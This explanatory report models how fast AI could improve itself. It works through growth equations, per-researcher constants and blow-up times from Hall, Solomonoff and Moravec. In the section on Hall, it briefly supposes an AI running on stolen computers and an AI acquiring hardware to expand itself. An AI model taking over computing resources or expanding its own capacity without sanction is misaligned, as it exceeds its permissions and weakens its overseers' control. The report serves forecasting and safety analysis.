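# Modelling the rate of AI self-improvement from human-equivalent research effort and hardware growth

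## What a self-improvement model contains and the growth curves it can produce

A self-improvement model is a set of equations for estimating how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would improve once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Most models start from a known trend, usually the falling price of computation, and calculate how it changes when AI joins or replaces the researchers behind it. The result can be a change too small to notice, a faster but steady pace, or progress that keeps speeding up. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), AI systems at the developer Anthropic were already completing 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year.

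The British mathematician I. J. Good put forward the underlying idea in 1965. He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* quotes the passage, then surveys later attempts to express the idea mathematically. Good's argument includes no rate of improvement. Each machine might take a century to design a better one, or the gains might shrink so quickly that progress stops. Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and J. Storrs Hall in 2008 added numbers and reached opposite results.

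### The parts of a model

Every self-improvement model has a quantity that improves, workers who improve it, a rule linking their work to the improvement, and a rule for how improvement adds workers. Without the last rule, the model has no feedback and is just an ordinary forecast of a technology trend.

Modellers usually write the improving quantity as A. A may be the amount of computation a dollar buys. Moore's Law is strictly the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but in these models it usually means the steady exponential fall in the price of computation. A may also be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed amount of computing power yields. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats software as the classic case of AI development feeding back on itself, and adds that other parts of AI development can do this too.

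Or A may be capability itself, which is much harder to put on a scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess. Elo ratings, the standard scores for players, are logarithms of an underlying playing strength, so if the ratings of chess programs rise linearly, their underlying strength is growing exponentially. A modeller who describes capability growth as exponential therefore has to state which scale is being used.

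The workers are people, AI systems or both, so a model needs a common unit to add up their work. One human equivalent is the amount of work by AI that matches what one human researcher would produce in the same time. A thousand copies of a system that each do half a researcher's work make 500 human equivalents. GovAI puts today's frontier AI researchers in the thousands, and expects that copies of AI systems could add the equivalent of millions. An obvious weakness of the unit is that counting only the total implies that enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, a leading figure behind OpenAI's early language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects that as implausible and models separately which tasks AI can do at all.

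The simplest rule linking work to improvement is that each researcher adds a fixed amount to A's growth rate. Hall calculated this amount by dividing the rate of Moore's Law by the number of people who kept it going. The simplest rule for adding workers, in Ord's version, is that AI labour equals computing power times software efficiency. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Cheaper hardware has a similar effect because the same budget buys more machines.

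### Stating a growth rate

People describe the same growth as a doubling time, a yearly percentage or a continuous growth rate. The continuous growth rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a quantity, and it equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the doubling time in years. Take a doubling every 18 months:

- continuous growth rate: 0.693 / 1.5 = 0.46
- growth over one year: e^0.46 = 1.59, a rise of 59%

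To go back from the percentage, take the natural logarithm of 1.59, which is 0.46 again.

The continuous rate is convenient for modelling because continuous rates can be added. If hardware and software each improve at a continuous rate of 0.46 a year, together they improve at 0.92, a rise of about 152% in a year. Adding their annual percentage increases would wrongly give 118%. For the same reason, a modeller can divide a trend among researchers: if a thousand equally productive people sustain a rate of 0.46, each accounts for 0.00046 of it.

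### The growth equation

Suppose the growth rate of A is proportional to the number of workers. A fixed human workforce then produces a constant growth rate, which is exponential growth. Now let AI do the work, with the number of AI workers proportional to A. The growth rate becomes proportional to A as well, and the amount that A gains per year, which is A times its growth rate, becomes proportional to A squared. If each step of progress is harder than the one before, the power is lower than 2. One equation covers all of these cases:

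dA/dt = kA^m

The left side is the speed at which A is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent m sets the shape of the curve. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(m−1). As A rises, this rate falls if m is below 1, stays constant if m is 1, and rises if m is above 1.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^m and integrate from the starting value A₀.

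**For m below 1**, A(t) = [A₀^(1−m) + (1−m)kt]^(1/(1−m)). A grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The curve is a straight line when m = 0, quadratic when m = 0.5, and slower than a straight line when m is negative. Growth that is slower than exponential can still be fast enough to matter on a human timescale. With m = 0.999, as Ord notes, A eventually grows like the thousandth power of time, and people living through the early part would not notice the difference from an exponential.

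**When m = 1**, A(t) = A₀e^(kt), so every doubling takes equally long. Economists call this case a knife-edge because any other value of m, however close to 1, eventually gives a different kind of curve.

**For m above 1**, A(t) = [A₀^(−(m−1)) − (m−1)kt]^(−1/(m−1)). The growth rate itself keeps rising, which makes the growth explosive. The bracket also shrinks steadily and hits zero at the blow-up time

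T = 1/(k(m−1)A₀^(m−1))

at which A is infinite. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is singular. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derive the same date for the case k = 1. In this equation all explosive growth is singular, though with other equations, or with a fixed delay in the loop, growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity.

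Every curve in the table starts at A = 1 with k = 0.462, an initial growth rate that would double A every 18 months. The curves differ only in their exponent.

| m | Growth | First doubling | Each later doubling | A after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 10 years | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | straight line | 2.16 years | twice as long as the last | 1.46 | 1.92 | 2.85 | 5.6 | never |
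| 0.5 | quadratic | 1.79 years | 1.41 times as long | 1.52 | 2.14 | 3.70 | 11 | never |
| 1 | exponential | 1.50 years | equally long | 1.59 | 2.52 | 6.35 | 102 | never |
| 1.5 | singular | 1.27 years | 0.71 times as long | 1.69 | 3.46 | 174 | – | 4.33 years |
| 2 | singular | 1.08 years | half as long | 1.86 | 13.2 | – | – | 2.16 years |

Growth becomes infinite in finite time when m > 1 because each doubling takes only 2^(1−m) times as long as the one before. With m = 2, the doublings take 1.08 years, then 0.54, then 0.27, and infinitely many of them fit into 2.16 years. With the same start and m = 1.01, growth still becomes infinite, but only after 216 years.

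After one year the five curves lie between 1.46 and 1.86, close enough that a noisy measurement could fail to distinguish neighbouring ones. After four years one is at 2.85, another is at 174, and a third has passed its blow-up date. Ord goes further, warning that measurements over a limited stretch of progress can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth unless the modeller assumes a particular form of equation, because growth further along the curve can make up for a weak start or undo a strong one.

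Accelerating growth also makes "doubling time" ambiguous, and different uses of the term can shift the blow-up date by more than half a year. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) give an example with m = 1.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If 4.5 months describes the growth rate at the start, the blow-up comes after 16.65 months, and the first doubling takes only 3.94 months because growth speeds up during it. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after 19 months. A modeller who uses 1/4.5 as the monthly growth rate, leaving out the factor of 0.693, gets 11.5 months.

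### What an infinity in the equation means

Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects anything to become infinite. Sandberg compares them with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, whose equations also contain infinities. Physicists treat those infinities as limits of the theory and still use it everywhere else. Likewise, when a growth model reaches infinity at some point, something the model leaves out will take over before then. Sandberg judges a model's plausibility mainly by how well it fits past and present growth.

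Sandberg describes a stricter argument from some growth economists, which rules out every exponent except 1, the exponential case. Above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite future date, and below 1, it must have started from zero at a finite past date. The argument works only if a single equation must hold for all time, which is a demanding requirement for a simple model. If the argument also considered physical limits, it would rule out exponential growth too. Exponential growth often describes the early part of a process that later levels off into an S-shaped curve, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that frictions will bend singular growth into an S-shape too.

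Some measures can also reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. This becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes, while its percentage of correct answers only rises to 100%.

A singular curve remains useful until the omitted factor starts to limit the growth of A. Ord points out that if A levels off only after rising by many orders of magnitude, the curve could be accurate for most of that rise, even if the rise is brief.

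A less encouraging example is the 1960 population forecast by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted some two thousand years of world population estimates to a curve of the m = 2 kind. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of about five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling times that the curve implied: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

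The date passed with a little over 8 billion people alive, up from roughly 3 billion in 1960. The equation had no term for people choosing to have fewer children, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Sandberg says population left the curve around 1970, while a historian whom Gibbs interviewed puts the break at about 1993. On an m = 2 curve, each doubling takes half of the time that remains, and 1993 is halfway from 1960 to 2026. So the curve, which had fitted two millennia of earlier data, held for at most one doubling after 1960.

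### The choices a modeller has to make

The equation leaves k and m open, and most of the work in a self-improvement model goes into justifying values for them, or into replacing the equation where it is too simple. The choices build on one another roughly in this order:

1. How much of a trend's growth to credit to one researcher.
2. Whether a growing AI workforce speeds up the hardware trend that feeds it, as in Solomonoff's equations.
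3. How quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive when the feedback loops together outweigh these diminishing returns.
4. Which figures to use for today's research effort, hardware growth and software progress.
5. How many human equivalents a given amount of AI work is worth.
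6. How far a shortage of computing power for experiments holds the extra workers back.
7. How long each round of improvement takes, and which physical limits eventually stop it.

With these settled, the modeller can run the complete model and check it against the historical record.

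## Estimating what one researcher contributes

In "Engineering Utopia", the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall estimated how much a single researcher contributes. He wanted to know whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that a superhuman machine would appear almost overnight. He presented the paper in 2008 at a workshop attached to AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI able to handle as wide a range of tasks as people can). He restated the calculation in February 2009 in the Foresight Institute essay *Singularity, part 3*.

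The per-researcher constant, p, is the trend's growth rate g divided by the number of researchers N:

p = g/N

Hall estimated N by assuming that 1% of the US population are scientists and engineers, and that 1% of those are in fields related to cognitive science, the study of how minds work. With a population of about 300 million, that gives 30,000 people. For g, he assumed that these people improve AI as fast as Moore's Law improves hardware. He gives the result as 0.00002.

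Multiplying the constant by 30,000 gives a rate of 0.6. An 18-month doubling has a continuous rate of 0.46, which would make the constant 0.000015, or 0.00002 when rounded. The difference between the two rates barely changes Hall's first result but greatly changes his second.

Hall set year zero at the arrival of the first AI that can learn and improve itself at a human level, and assumed that it does the work of one human researcher. He therefore did not have to predict when that AI would arrive. The date would have been hard to estimate because Hall's *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006) had put the computing power of a human-equivalent machine at anywhere from 10 to 10,000 teraops (trillions of operations per second). At a growth rate of 0.6, hardware takes more than eleven years to get from the low end of that range to the high end.

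### One AI improving itself

Let A be the AI's size in human equivalents, starting at 1, and suppose the AI spends all its time on self-improvement. Hall calls the outcome "essentially flat" without giving a doubling time, but we can calculate one from the constant.

If the AI's research output stays at one human equivalent however much the AI improves, A keeps growing at rate p and doubles in 0.693 / 0.00002 years, or about 35,000 years. Equivalently, 30,000 researchers would double A in 1.16 years, so one researcher would take 30,000 times as long.

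If every improvement also makes the AI a more productive researcher, its growth rate is pA, and

dA/dt = pA²

This is the growth equation with m = 2. Its solution from A = 1 is A = 1/(1 − pt), which reaches 2 when pt is one half, after 25,000 years, and goes to infinity at 50,000 years. Over the first forty years, about the length of a career, the AI improves by 0.08%. A curve that goes to infinity in finite time can therefore be nearly flat on any timescale that people care about.

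Both figures assume full-time effort. Hall thought 10% more realistic, which makes the doublings ten times longer: 250,000 years with feedback and 350,000 without.

### Why the AI should get a job

The 10% comes from economics. An AI in the ordinary economy has to pay for power, space and equipment like any other enterprise, so the most it can spend on improving itself is its profit margin. Even 10% would be a thousand times the share of resources that Hall thought human society devoted to improving AI. In his view, an AI running on a laboratory's equipment could work on itself full-time, but AI laboratories have small budgets. He thought an AI running on stolen computers was unlikely to devote more than 10% of its resources to improving itself.

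Given those numbers, Hall argued, a human-level AI should work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. When the price of computation falls at a continuous rate of 0.6, the same salary buys 82% more computation each year, whereas a year of full-time research on itself improves the AI by 0.002%. By the same reasoning, an AI that designs good chips should sell its designs and buy better software with the proceeds, because specialising and trading still gives it the fastest upgrade.

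An AI that keeps buying hardware eventually becomes large enough to match Moore's Law through its own research, and could then stop trading. With Hall's constant, this break-even size is 30,000 human equivalents at full effort, or 300,000 at 10% effort. If the AI grew at 0.6 a year through purchases alone, it would reach 30,000 in about 17 years and 300,000 in about 21.

Hall answers that the break-even point moves. Once human-level AI costs less than a person of similar ability, everybody can buy it, and the number of minds working on AI and computer hardware also grows at the Moore's Law rate. In Hall's example, you may get better at building chips, but Intel will too. By the time the lone AI has grown from 1 human equivalent to 30,000, the field has grown from 30,000 to 900 million.

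He describes this conclusion as very robust. It holds, he writes, even if the AI reinvests everything and the trend needs only 1% as many researchers as he estimated. The arithmetic supports him:

| Researchers behind the trend | Constant p | Yearly gain from one full-time AI | First doubling with feedback | First doubling without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (Hall's hundredfold cut) | 0.002 | 0.2% | 250 years | 350 years |
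| 30,000 (Hall's estimate) | 0.00002 | 0.002% | 25,000 years | 35,000 years |
| 300,000 (ten times his estimate) | 0.000002 | 0.0002% | 250,000 years | 350,000 years |

The doubling time is proportional to the head count, so even if the head count is off by a factor of 100, a lone AI would still be far too slow to keep up with a market that doubles in little more than a year.

This is a strong argument about a small AI deciding whether to work alone. It depends on other people selling their improvements and on the AI being tiny compared with the field. It also sets no limit on how fast the field can move. Hall notes that the extra minds would speed up progress and push prices below the old trend, but he leaves this feedback loop out of the calculation that follows.

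### Thirty thousand copies

Hall calls his second case fanciful. The 30,000 cognitive scientists build an AI that can do the research of any one of them. They start 30,000 copies, resign, and hand over their salaries to rent commercial servers for the copies to run on. At first the machines do exactly as much research as the people did. Then two things make the workforce grow:

- Computation gets cheaper at the Moore's Law rate, so the same salaries rent more of it.
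- The copies' research makes their own software more efficient. Hall cites a few studies that found a "(very) rough parity" between software progress and Moore's Law, and uses the same rate for both.

The workforce therefore grows at twice the Moore's Law rate. Hall says that it reaches about 5 billion human equivalents after ten years.

He does not show the calculation, so the check here is this report's own. Two trends at a continuous rate of 0.6 add up to 1.2 a year, or 12 over ten years:

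30,000 × e^12 = 30,000 × 162,755 ≈ 4.9 billion

That matches, as does Hall's remark that after two years the AI is doing 11 times as much programming as a person could, since e^2.4 is 11.0. The 11 includes the gain from cheaper hardware; software alone would give 3.3. Hall also describes the growth as approximately 300% a year, but at a rate of 1.2 the workforce multiplies by 3.3 each year, a rise of about 230%.

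With an 18-month doubling for each trend, the result is very different. The combined rate is 0.92, and ten years contain 13.3 doublings of 9 months each:

30,000 × 2^13.3 ≈ 310 million

Hall's answer is about 16 times larger. A likely explanation is that a doubling every 18 months is a rise of 59% a year, and 59% looks very much like a rate of 0.6. Used as a continuous rate, however, 0.6 means a rise of 82% a year and a doubling every 14 months. The slip may not have happened. The Foresight Institute essay states no doubling time, and Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, had assumed a faster trend still, in which computers of the same cost become 1,000 times as fast in ten years. The size of the workforce after ten years depends heavily on the choice:

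| Pace of hardware and of software | Continuous rate of each | Workforce multiplies each year by | Human equivalents after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold in ten years | 0.69 | 3.98 | 30 billion |
| Continuous rate of 0.6 | 0.60 | 3.32 | 4.9 billion |
| Doubling every 18 months | 0.46 | 2.52 | 310 million |
| Doubling every 2 years | 0.35 | 2.00 | 31 million |

Confusing yearly and continuous rates makes little difference when growth is slow. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of an investor with $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest who reinvests 80% of the income. The money grows as e^(0.04t) with continuous reinvestment and as 1.04^t with yearly reinvestment, and after ten years the two formulas differ by less than 1%. At Hall's rates, the same confusion changes the result by a factor of 16, and a modeller who adds the two yearly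 percentages instead gets only about 70 million. A modeller can easily catch the mistake by dividing 0.693 by the rate before using it and checking that the result is the intended doubling time.

Whichever rate is right, the growth is exponential, but Hall considered it an upper bound because most technologies follow S-curves and because the slowest-improving component, perhaps memory or communications, would hold back the rest. He also did not expect an entire profession to resign and donate its salaries.

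The bound has another weakness, which is that it uses different rules for software growth in the two cases. Hardware can keep its old pace in this scenario because other people still make it, but the copies produce the software themselves. For the lone AI, each researcher adds a fixed 0.00002 to the growth rate. For the copies, the growth rate of software stays at 0.6 while the number of researchers rises from 30,000 to 4.9 billion, so each one's contribution must fall about 160,000-fold in ten years. If each contribution stayed fixed, the workforce would speed up its own growth, as it does in Solomonoff's 1985 model, which *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI* (Hall, 2013) later revised.

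Output per researcher could fall, since economists have measured such falls over time. Sandberg mentions Rescher's law, which holds that the total number of first-rate scientific findings rises only with the logarithm of cumulative investment. Exponentially growing investment then yields findings at a steady pace. If every finding improved software by the same percentage, software would grow at a constant rate, as Hall assumed. But a modeller who wants that result has to justify it, because it determines whether the copies' growth is exponential or explosive.

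### What goes into the constant

Hall's head count covers only the United States, and he warns of a wide margin for error, partly because many cognitive scientists work elsewhere. Adding them would lower p, and so would including indirect contributors, such as the engineers who write programming tools. Counting only those who produce the important advances would raise it. The 1% share of scientists and engineers comes from National Science Foundation figures, but the further 1% for cognitive science is a round number for which Hall gives no source. Using current head counts would also change p.

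The choice of trend is harder to defend, because cognitive scientists do not produce Moore's Law. Hall attributes general progress in computer hardware and software to perhaps ten times as many people, about 300,000, and dividing the rate among them gives 0.000002. He gets the larger constant by assuming that AI improves at the Moore's Law rate and crediting this improvement to the smaller group. That assumption was a guess in 2009, and any error in it carries over to the constant. A sounder calculation would credit each trend to the people who work on it, which means semiconductor industry researchers for chip prices and AI researchers for software efficiency.

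Even if the right people are counted, dividing by the head count attributes to them everything that drives the trend, including factories, money and their computers. Yudkowsky tried to estimate the computers' share by imagining that Intel's engineers in 2008 had to work on machines from 1998. He guessed that Moore's Law would slow from a doubling every 18 months to one every 19, a loss of about 5% of the growth rate. A commenter replied that modern chips need simulations that old machines could not run. Yudkowsky thought Intel would cope by linking many old computers together, but acknowledged that he had never worked there. If the commenter was right, much of p is due to the equipment rather than the researcher, and an AI worker without that equipment would contribute much less.

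Yudkowsky also asks whether Moore's Law depends on calendar time or on the time researchers spend thinking. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so each calendar year has brought a year of thought, and past data fit both views equally well. He prefers thinking time because of what is known about how chips improve. If progress were limited by something else, such as how long a factory takes to build, extra researchers would add little and p would be useless for forecasting.

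### Average and marginal output

The constant is an average, but a forecaster usually needs the marginal output, which is how much progress speeds up when one more researcher joins. The two are equal only if doubling the number of researchers always doubles their output. Yudkowsky doubts that it does. He writes that "ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year" what a hundred can do in a hundred years, although both groups put in 10,000 years of work. People duplicate each other's efforts, and some steps have to wait for others to finish.

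Modellers describe this with a crowding exponent, λ, by making research output proportional to N^λ. A value of 1 means that twice the researchers do twice the work. Suppose instead that λ is 0.5, so that output rises with the square root of the head count, and that 30,000 researchers still produce a rate of 0.6. The average remains 0.00002 per person, but:

- one more researcher joining the 30,000 adds 0.00001, half the average;
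- one researcher working entirely alone produces 0.0035, about 173 times the average.

Hall's average is therefore too high for an AI joining a crowded field. It is too low for an AI working alone, because it already includes the waste that comes from crowding. The correction for the lone AI is larger than the factor of 100 in Hall's robustness claim, but his conclusion still holds, because at a rate of 0.0035 and without feedback, the AI takes 200 years to double.

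Rescher's law implies a similar gap. If total investment has grown a thousandfold since the law's starting point, the average unit of investment has produced about seven times as many first-rate findings as the latest unit. According to Sandberg, second-rate findings may grow in direct proportion to investment and still have some use, so the gap depends on how much of the trend comes from rare breakthroughs rather than routine work.

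Some of the crowding may affect only humans. In a discussion of the economics of AI published by Epoch AI, one participant suggests that AI developers could build a single integrated mind two, three or four times larger instead of hiring that many employees. This is speculative, but if it is right, a λ estimated from human teams would overstate the crowding penalty for AI.

### An AI with different abilities

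Hall treats the first AI as one human equivalent in everything, including research on itself. JamesG, commenting on the Foresight Institute essay, objected that a computer that could think like a person would still have a computer's abilities. He argued that people can hold about seven numbers in their heads, while a machine could hold trillions and calculate with all of them accurately, so AI would improve itself many times faster than people could. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, likewise note that general intelligence need not be human-like, and that machines can often do a job faster, for longer and with fewer errors.

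Hall's essay already contains a reply, since he thought that many stories of an overnight takeoff were circular because they "seem to assume hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point". By his constant, an AI would need to do the research of 30,000 average people to match Moore's Law alone from the first day, and the work of roughly ten million to double itself in one day. An AI 100 times as good as a human researcher would take 250 years to double itself for the first time, as the top row of the head-count table shows. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the related complaint that philosophers' arguments for rapid self-improvement rest on growth assumptions without enough support.

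Hall also doubted that an AI would program far better than it did everything else, because the hardest part of programming is deciding what a program should do, which takes the full range of human abilities. If automatic programming were easy, he argued, simpler AI tools would already have made human programmers drastically more productive, but in 2009 he saw steady progress and no explosion.

That last argument looks weaker now. Hall predicted in 2007 that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", and that unlimited self-improvement would require a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists. GovAI's figures for Anthropic show that AI instead became useful for programming and research early. This is some evidence for JamesG's view that an AI's abilities need not match a person's.

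Hall's charge of circularity still applies to a scenario with one brilliant machine, but it is much weaker against a scenario with many ordinary ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that even an AI that was expensive to develop could be cheap to copy, and Sandberg expects extremely rapid growth if mental labour becomes copyable. A developer that can afford to run 30,000 copies of a research-level AI has as many researchers on the first day as Hall counted in the entire field, even if no copy is better than a person.

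## Letting a growing AI workforce speed up the hardware trend

In Hall's calculation, the 30,000 copies can rent more computation every year because its price keeps falling, but their growing numbers don't make the price fall faster. Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of machine learning, had modelled this effect more than twenty years earlier in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He used one equation for how money adds AI researchers and another for how researchers cut the price of computation. Their combined solution reaches infinity within a few years or decades.

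### Solomonoff's two equations

Solomonoff measures the computer science community, people and machines together, by a single number c, which is 1 at the start. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x, also 1 at the start, and t is the time in years. The first equation describes spending:

dc/dt = Rx

R is the yearly budget for AI. R = 1 means that, at constant prices, one year's spending would buy machines with the capacity of the entire human community. The machines stay in use after purchase, so c accumulates.

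The second equation describes research:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The left side is the continuous growth rate of x. If c stays at 1, this rate is A, so A is the pace of Moore's Law with no AI help. Solomonoff assumed that the price of computation halves every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Once the machines match the human community, c is 2 and the price halves every two years.

To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = Acx and divide the first by it. This gives dc/dx = R/(Ac), or c dc = (R/A) dx. Integrating from the starting point, where both quantities are 1, gives

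(c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1)

Multiplying by A and rearranging shows that Rx equals A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Since Rx is also dc/dt,

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the squared term dominates and the community follows the growth equation with m = 2, so it reaches infinity in finite time for every positive R. With no budget, c stays at 1 and the old exponential growth continues.

The blow-up time T comes from integrating dc/(dc/dt) from c = 1 to infinity. If R is above A/2, let b = √(2R/A − 1), and then T = (2/(Ab)) arctan b. If R is below A/2, let a = √(1 − 2R/A), and then T = (1/(Aa)) ln((1 + a)/(1 − a)). These formulas give slightly earlier dates than Solomonoff printed:

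| Budget R | Solomonoff's blow-up time | Exact blow-up time | Community has doubled after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years | 0.9 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years | 5.3 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years | 15.1 years |

He does not explain how he got his figures. A step-by-step numerical calculation could easily be off by a tenth of a year, but an error that small would not affect his argument.

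The budget has surprisingly little effect on when the blow-up happens. Cutting it a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because anyone with a small budget can wait for ordinary Moore's Law to make the machines affordable. Below R = 0.01, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, the time computation takes to become ten times cheaper if its price halves every four years. However small the budget, the blow-up comes within 6.4 years after the community doubles.

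Solomonoff favoured the middle row. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, roughly enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. Forty years of repeated halving would reduce this to about $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R equal to 0.1.

He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, most likely because the price of computation would stop falling exponentially. But he still thought it very likely that the community would grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. In the exact solution, it reaches that size in the part of the curve where the equations are least trustworthy. The community reaches 10 times its original size after 9.8 years and 100 times after 10.9, six weeks before the blow-up. In the roughly one year between, computation becomes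 another 100 times cheaper, and by the end its price is halving every two weeks.

Solomonoff added that his figure for the hardware cost of a human-level machine might be 3 to 10 times too low. But he thought he had probably overestimated the machine needed to match the scientific community by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine could share all their information, while scientists have to talk to each other.

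### One constant, three outcomes

Solomonoff and Hall nearly agree on how productive researchers are. Dividing Solomonoff's rate of 0.1733 among 10,000 computer scientists gives 0.000017 per person, and Hall's constant is 0.00002. The values are close because Solomonoff assumed a much slower trend than Hall did but credited it to a much smaller community.

What separates them is which quantities they allow to change. The following derivation is this report's own, and it puts Hall's constant into Solomonoff's kind of feedback. Suppose N researchers work on making computation cheaper, each adding p to the growth rate of x:

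d(ln x)/dt = pN

If N stays at 1, the rate is 0.00002 a year and the result is flat. If N stays at 30,000, the rate is 0.6 and the result is an exponential with a doubling every 14 months. Now let the researchers be AI copies running on rented computers, with a fixed yearly rental budget that pays for 30,000 copies at the start. When computation becomes twice as cheap, the same budget pays for twice as many, so N = 30,000x and

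dx/dt = 0.6x²

The solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.6t), which goes to infinity after 1/0.6 = 1.67 years. The first doubling takes ten months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Who does the research | What stays fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | Its research output | Doubling every 35,000 years |
| One AI that becomes more productive as it improves | Nothing | Infinity after 50,000 years |
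| 30,000 people | The head count | Doubling every 14 months |
| 30,000 copies, Hall's version | The growth rates of hardware and software | Workforce doubles every 7 months |
| 30,000 copies, with feedback | The rental budget | Infinity after 1.67 years |
| 30,000 people and one AI, with feedback | The head count and the AI's rental budget | Infinity after 17.2 years |

When AI does all the research and nothing holds the trend to its old rate, the blow-up time is 1/(pN₀), where N₀ is the number of human equivalents on the first day. That is 50,000 years for one AI, 17 years for 3,000 copies, and less than two years for 30,000. The time shortens smoothly as N₀ rises, so no threshold separates the flat growth of a single AI from the explosive growth of a large workforce.

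The last row is awkward for Hall's picture of the small AI, because it has a single AI join the field and rent as much computation as a fixed salary will buy. The AI's contribution is negligible for about 17 years, while people keep the old trend going. By then the trend has made the AI as large as the whole profession, and the infinity comes almost at once. Hall's accountant avoids this only because it does accounting instead of joining the field.

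The figure of 1.67 years is also weak because it is based on attributing the hardware trend to Hall's 30,000 cognitive scientists, while he thought that about 300,000 people were behind hardware and software generally. If all 300,000 stay at work, each contributing 0.000002 to the growth rate, and the 30,000 copies join them with the same productivity, the initial growth rate is 0.66 instead of 0.6, and the blow-up comes after 4.0 years. The tenfold cut in the constant delays the blow-up by little more than two years because the human researchers keep hardware improving during the early phase, when the copies contribute little.

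### How much feedback is enough

The squared term in these equations comes from assuming that AI labour grows in step with cheaper computing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces this assumption, which recent models also apply to software efficiency, to Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec asked how much the feedback can weaken before the equations no longer produce an infinity.

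*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computer speed V as a function of world knowledge W, which researchers add to. It sets V = e^W, so each discovery multiplies speed by the same factor. If people alone add to knowledge, at a steady rate, then W = t and V = e^t, which is Moore's Law. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows at a rate equal to their speed, dW/dt = V. The solution is V = −1/t, where t starts negative and speed becomes infinite as t reaches zero.

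He considered a mixture, dW/dt = 1 + V, the most realistic model, where 1 is people's contribution and V is the computers'. Speed is then V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which looks like an ordinary exponential for a long time before rising more steeply. When the two contributions are equal, V is 1, and speed becomes infinite after one more doubling time at the original exponential rate, or 18 months if speed had been doubling every 18 months.

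Moravec thought V = e^W, in which computing speed V grows exponentially with knowledge W, was "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. He tried weaker versions and was surprised to find that knowledge still became infinite in a finite time when speed grew only with the exponential of the square root of knowledge, or of its fourth root. This did not happen when speed was proportional to knowledge. But if the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing grows as W², and knowledge again becomes infinite in a finite time.

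A cleaner version followed in Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, which looks at growth laws barely faster than dx/dt = x. All of these start at x = 1:

| dx/dt | Solution | Infinity at |
|---|---|---|
| x | e^t | never |
| x^((n+1)/n) | (n/(n − t))^n | t = n |
| x(1 + log x) | exp(e^t − 1) | never |
| x(1 + (log x)²) | exp(tan t) | t = π/2 |
| x(1 + log x)² | exp(t/(1 − t)) | t = 1 |

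The second row is the growth equation with an exponent slightly above 1. As n increases, the exponent approaches 1 and the solution takes longer to reach infinity, but it still does so at a finite date. With the single logarithm in the third row, the solution grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, the solution again reaches infinity at a finite date.

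Ord's paper gives the general test. If A grows at speed f(A), a small step dA takes time dA/f(A), so growing from A₀ to infinity takes a time equal to the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ upward. Growth is singular if f stays positive and this integral is finite. For f(A) = A log A, the integral is log(log A), which rises without limit, though extremely slowly. For f(A) = A(log A)^1.01, the integral converges.

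This matters for anyone who infers an infinity from an equation, because a modeller who chooses a power of A rules out these intermediate cases. For someone living through the growth, though, the difference could be small. If one unit of time is 2.16 years, so that ordinary growth means doubling every 18 months, the law x(1 + log x) makes computation about 190 million times cheaper in six and a half years, compared with 20 times cheaper under ordinary growth.

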